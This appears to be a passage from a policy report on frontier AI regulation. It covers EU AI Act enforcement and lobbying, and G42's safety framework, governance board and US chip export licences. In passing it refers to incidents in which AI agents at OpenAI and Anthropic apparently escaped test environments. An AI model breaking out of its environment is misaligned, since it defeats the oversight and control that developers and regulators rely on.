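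The Commission has promoted the gigafactories mainly as a source of computing capacity, energy efficiency and independence from foreign suppliers. It is unclear whether the contracts for using them will require any tests for dangerous capabilities. A general promise in the contracts to obey the AI Act would add little, since developers have to obey it anyway.

### Has the wish for European champions softened the rules?

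Governments have tried to protect their own developers. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct without immediate penalties. Mistral had lobbied against such rules, with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and held shares in it. The final law nevertheless included binding duties and fines.

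In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the EU to pause parts of the Act for two years. A year later an amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems, but not those for the most capable general-purpose models. The legislators said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Industry pressure probably contributed too, but it doesn't seem to have weakened the frontier safety duties. The amendment also requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources.

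Favouritism in enforcement is harder to judge. The two companies known to face inquiries are American, but their agents caused the incidents. The Commission would face a harder choice if a Mistral model broke out of a test environment, because European governments might depend on the model and own part of the company. American regulators' lenient treatment of public power plants and water utilities suggests that favouritism is a real risk in such cases.

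### Has the Act changed what developers do?

The clearest changes so far are in what companies document and tell officials. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to comply with European law. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model before the Commission could compel it. Virkkunen noted that such access would become mandatory where necessary from August. Anthropic may have expected this, but it also had its own good reasons to share a powerful security tool with network defenders.

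There is little evidence that the Act has changed a European release date. In 2024 Meta chose not to release a new image-processing Llama model in the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. That dispute was mainly about using people's data for training, which privacy law governs, and it came a year before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied.

The Act may have influenced tests or launches without outsiders noticing, because developers send their full model reports to the AI Office, not to the public. For example, the office might have persuaded a company to repeat a test or postpone a launch. The Commission could make the Act's effects much easier to judge by publishing anonymised examples of what its reviews changed.

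### Published duties and the objections to them

When duties are published, a developer can plan its tests years ahead, and outsiders can see whether officials treat companies alike. Before the Commission can fine a company, it must share its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The American export order against Anthropic came with no such procedure.

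The cost objection is strongest for smaller developers, because a company needs testers, security staff and lawyers whether it has a hundred customers or a hundred million. But a company that can afford to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations is rarely small. If its safety work cost €5 million a year and training a model cost €100 million, the duties would add about 5%. The same duties would be much harder to justify for a university or a start-up with a modest model, which is a good reason for the threshold.

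Critics also fear that the Act will delay new models in Europe. Its duties don't include a waiting period, so a developer that already tests its models should lose little time. A developer that has to add tests will lose more, and in some cases the law intends that delay. Companies could still face pointless delays if they don't know what the AI Office will accept, so it would help if the Office made decisions early and published its reasons.

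The most serious objection to the Act is weak enforcement. According to Pisonero Hernández, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in 2026, before its full powers began. The scientific panel and outside experts can help, but the office must oversee several developers that each release new models every few months. It has the right to inspect a model's weights and servers, but it will need enough skilled people to do so before the developer replaces the model.

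## State-backed AI developers in the United Arab Emirates

In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the state funds one leading AI developer, the Technology Innovation Institute, and the national security adviser oversees another, G42. Both promised in 2024 to write frontier safety rules, but by the end of 2025 only G42 had published any. G42's need for American chips explains why it published better than an order from the UAE government would. The US government gave up much of its power over those chips in July 2026, and there is still little public evidence that G42 applies its rules.

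### State ownership, outside investors and family ties

The Institute is the simplest case because it is a government research body. MGX is a state-backed firm that invests in AI companies and data centres. Its founding partners were G42 and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund.

G42's ownership is harder to establish. Microsoft calls it "the UAE's sovereign AI company", and Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024) reports that the country's national security adviser oversees it. The adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and chairs MGX. None of this shows that the state owns most of G42's shares. Microsoft holds a minority stake that it bought for $1.5 billion, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board as part of the deal.

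A majority owner can replace a company's managers. A minority investor like Microsoft usually can't, but it can learn a lot from a board seat and threaten to withhold its technology. A family tie gives no formal rights, but few managers would refuse a request from a national security adviser who is also the president's brother. In Fisman and Wang's Chinese data, personal ties predicted worker deaths more consistently than state shareholdings did, so G42's leadership may matter more for safety than the exact size of the state's stake.

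### What the two developers promised in Seoul

G42 and the Institute were among 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government says the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't sufficiently reduce its risks. They also had to publish, by early 2025, the thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty.

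G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025. The Institute had published nothing by December of that year, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list maintained by the American nonprofit evaluator METR. Private signatories such as Mistral had also missed the deadline, so state ownership can't be the whole explanation. The Institute may test its models without having a published policy. But it releases the weights of its Falcon models and can't recall them, so outsiders have good reason to want its thresholds in advance.

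### How G42's framework works

G42 wrote its framework with help from METR and SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the main provisions, which set a biological threshold and a cyber threshold. A model reaches the biological threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or help design a new weapon that is substantially more damaging. It reaches the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that cause critical damage.

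1. G42 first runs preliminary tests on public and in-house benchmarks. If its model does worse on the public ones than an outside model that is definitely below a threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too.
2. If the preliminary tests can't rule out a dangerous capability, G42 tests the model in more depth. It uses methods such as fine-tuning and software tools to find out what the model can do at its best, and may test an Arabic or Hindi model in that language.
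3. If the model reaches a threshold, G42 applies stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. It also adds a higher threshold to the framework, with stricter safeguards attached.
4. If G42 can't achieve the necessary safeguards against misuse, it must restrict the model's deployment. If it can't protect the weights well enough, it must stop developing the model's capabilities further.

The safeguards have four levels:

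| Level | Protection against misuse | Protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No new safeguards for catastrophic risks | No new safeguards for catastrophic risks |
| 2 | A determined user can't reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful attacks | Theft by criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored groups is highly unlikely |
| 3 | Withstands sophisticated attempts at misuse | Withstands concerted attempts with state support |
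| 4 | Withstands concerted attempts with state support | Withstands concerted attempts with state support |

G42's summary mentions open-source release only at the lowest security level. The top two security levels have almost the same goal, so it is unclear what level 4 would add. There is also no threshold for loss of control. G42 lists autonomous operation only as a possible future addition, so an escape like those at OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't by itself cross a threshold.

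The presumption in step 1 saves a small developer from repeating expensive tests on a weak model, but it can be wrong. Suppose an outside model answers 60% of a biology benchmark correctly and experts have judged it harmless. A G42 model that scores 55% would need no further tests. But if refusals lowered its score by ten points, a user who got around them would have a model that scores 65%, higher than the one judged harmless. G42 promises to overcome refusals in its evaluations, though this probably applies only to the in-depth ones.

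G42's Frontier AI Governance Board oversees all of this. Its members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. No outside expert or Emirati regulator has a seat. The board reviews G42's most capable models and reports serious breaches to the executive leadership committee, which also approves changes to the framework.

### Does G42 follow its own rules?

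G42's framework compares well with those of other developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, based largely on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42's score of 24% was the third highest, behind Anthropic's 34% and OpenAI's 33%. Microsoft got 18%, which was also the median. G42 did best on governance, partly because it promises independent internal audits and annual external ones. It did worse on the precision of its thresholds and on commitments to share test results.

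Stelling and colleagues did this work at SaferAI, which they disclose had helped write G42's framework. They also judged only what companies promised, so a company could get a high score without ever running a test.

There is much less evidence of what G42 does in practice. G42 has presented an "X-Risks Leaderboard" as its way of testing models for cyber, chemical and biological risks, according to Finance Middle East. In its launch announcement, G42 also promised a transparency report with key findings and risk assessments, which its summary says it must publish every year. The first report was therefore due around February 2026, when the last phase of G42's plan was also due to begin. It is unclear whether G42 published it. G42's web pages about the framework contain no test results for any of its models.

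G42 may not yet have needed the stricter rules. In December 2025, METR quoted G42's framework as an example from companies that had not yet trained and deployed a frontier model. In May 2026, G42's download page listed no newer version. G42 promised to update the framework when a model reaches a threshold, so this suggests that either no model had reached one or G42 hadn't kept its promise. Outsiders would need the test results to know which.

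### What American partners and officials required

The United States has influenced G42 mainly because it makes or controls the technology that G42 needs. American officials worried that China could get advanced technology through the company. In late 2023, G42 said it would cut ties with Chinese technology firms and sell its investments in China, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*.

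Microsoft's investment followed in April 2024. The Biden administration "largely orchestrated" it, according to Nover's *Biden, Microsoft, and the United Arab Emirates*. The two companies also signed a binding Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they wrote in close consultation with both governments. It commits them to meet or exceed American standards in several areas:

- cybersecurity and physical security
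- export controls and the transfer of technology
- checks on who their customers are
- data protection and "responsible AI".

Customer checks make it harder for a banned company to rent computing power under another name, and they could also help keep out a terrorist group. "Responsible AI" is the only item that clearly concerns how a model behaves, and it may require little. No general federal law in the United States required developers to test for dangerous capabilities, so a promise to match American standards wouldn't necessarily have led to such tests. The full agreement could be more demanding than Microsoft's public description of it.

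Microsoft also needed export licences for the chips in its Emirati data centres. It accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there under the Biden administration, and in September 2025 the Trump administration let it ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. Microsoft says it had to meet strong cybersecurity and national security conditions for the earlier licences, and that the later ones came with "updated and stringent technology safeguards".

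| Condition | Diversion of chips or technology | Security of weights | Model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42's break with Chinese firms (2023) | Yes | Indirectly | No |
| Assurance agreement (2024) | Yes | Probably | Possibly, under "responsible AI" |
| Microsoft's chip licences (to 2025) | Probably | Probably | None made public |
| Licence-free access for approved companies (2026) | Yes | None reported | None reported |

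The US government cares about the security of model weights partly because Microsoft uses these chips to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If Microsoft stores those models' weights in the Emirates, a thief there could steal an American frontier model.

### Washington gives up the licence

On 10 July 2026 the US Commerce Department let the Emirati government and approved companies buy advanced AI chips without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the approved companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American firms such as Amazon and xAI. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reported that the UAE was the first Arab country to receive this trusted status.

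The Commerce Department justified the change mainly by citing the UAE's help against Iran and its trade with and investment in the United States. These may be good reasons to trust an ally with chips, but they aren't evidence that Emirati companies test their models well.

MGX got a smaller concession, with Commerce saying it would "favorably review" licence applications for chips and servers involving the firm. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from a company affiliated with President Trump's family. This doesn't prove that MGX received a favour. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and possible risks to national security.

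Licences are most useful for imposing safety requirements when chips arrive in batches. Suppose Washington approved 60,000 chips for a developer in six equal batches and required an outside test of its models before each one. A developer that failed the fourth test would keep the 30,000 chips it already had but not receive the other 30,000. Once a developer can buy chips freely, officials have to revoke its approved status to stop further sales, which would be a much more serious diplomatic step.

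The US Commerce Department could still restore some of this influence. It finalised another AI export rule in November, as Combs (2026) reported in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*, but it is unclear whether the rule changes the Emirates' position.

### Domestic direction or the need for chips?

G42 published a safety framework and the Institute did not, which suggests that the Emirati government was not pushing developers to publish them. The state pays for the Institute's work, so the Institute should have been the easiest developer to direct. The government could still easily have told G42 to adopt safety rules. G42 and the Institute signed the Seoul commitments on the same day, which suggests some coordination or at least a shared wish to look responsible abroad.

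The need for chips fits the order of events better. G42 broke with its Chinese suppliers, made its deal with Microsoft, signed the Seoul commitments five weeks later and published its framework the following February. G42 had to convince American officials that it was trustworthy, and a safety framework written with respected Western organisations would have helped. The Institute probably needed American chips too, but it had no comparable deal with Microsoft to protect.

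This explanation also has weaknesses. None of the known American conditions required a framework with biological and cyber thresholds. Amazon and Anthropic signed the same Seoul commitments as G42 without needing a licence to buy chips at home. G42 also sells to businesses and governments that may ask about safety, and its own responsible AI staff may have pushed for the framework. American pressure probably made G42 more willing to adopt safety rules, while the Seoul commitments and its outside advisers determined the framework's contents.

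If G42 adopted its rules mainly to get chips, it has less reason to pay for audits and publish reports after the July decision. If it keeps doing both, the chips were probably not its only reason, although Microsoft could also insist on the audits and reports through its board seat and the assurance agreement.

### Who would reveal a failure?

A state that backs a developer, regulates it and buys from it has little reason to publicise its failures. American regulators punish public utilities less severely than private ones, and the Emirati state has a stronger interest in G42 than most governments have in a water utility. G42's security levels are also supposed to stop foreign states from stealing a model, so they can't address misuse by the company's own leadership or by an official who oversees it and could use the model without stealing it.

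The state has reason to find dangerous flaws privately, because its ministries could suffer if a model leaked secrets or attacked a network. The national security adviser could also order a fix faster than a court could. Foreign customers and other developers are the most likely to be left uninformed, and might never hear about a flaw that also affected them.

Outside partners only partly solve this problem. Microsoft can question G42 from its seat on the board, but it plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, and a scandal would hurt it too. The US government may hesitate to press G42 because it wants the UAE's help against Iran. G42's external auditors could be more independent if G42 lets them publish what they find.

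Falcon's open weights offer a more reliable check because outsiders can test the models without the Institute's permission. They cannot do this with a closed model inside an Emirati ministry. The US government could have made outside tests of such closed models a condition of its chip licences, and would have had the most power to insist on them before July 2026.
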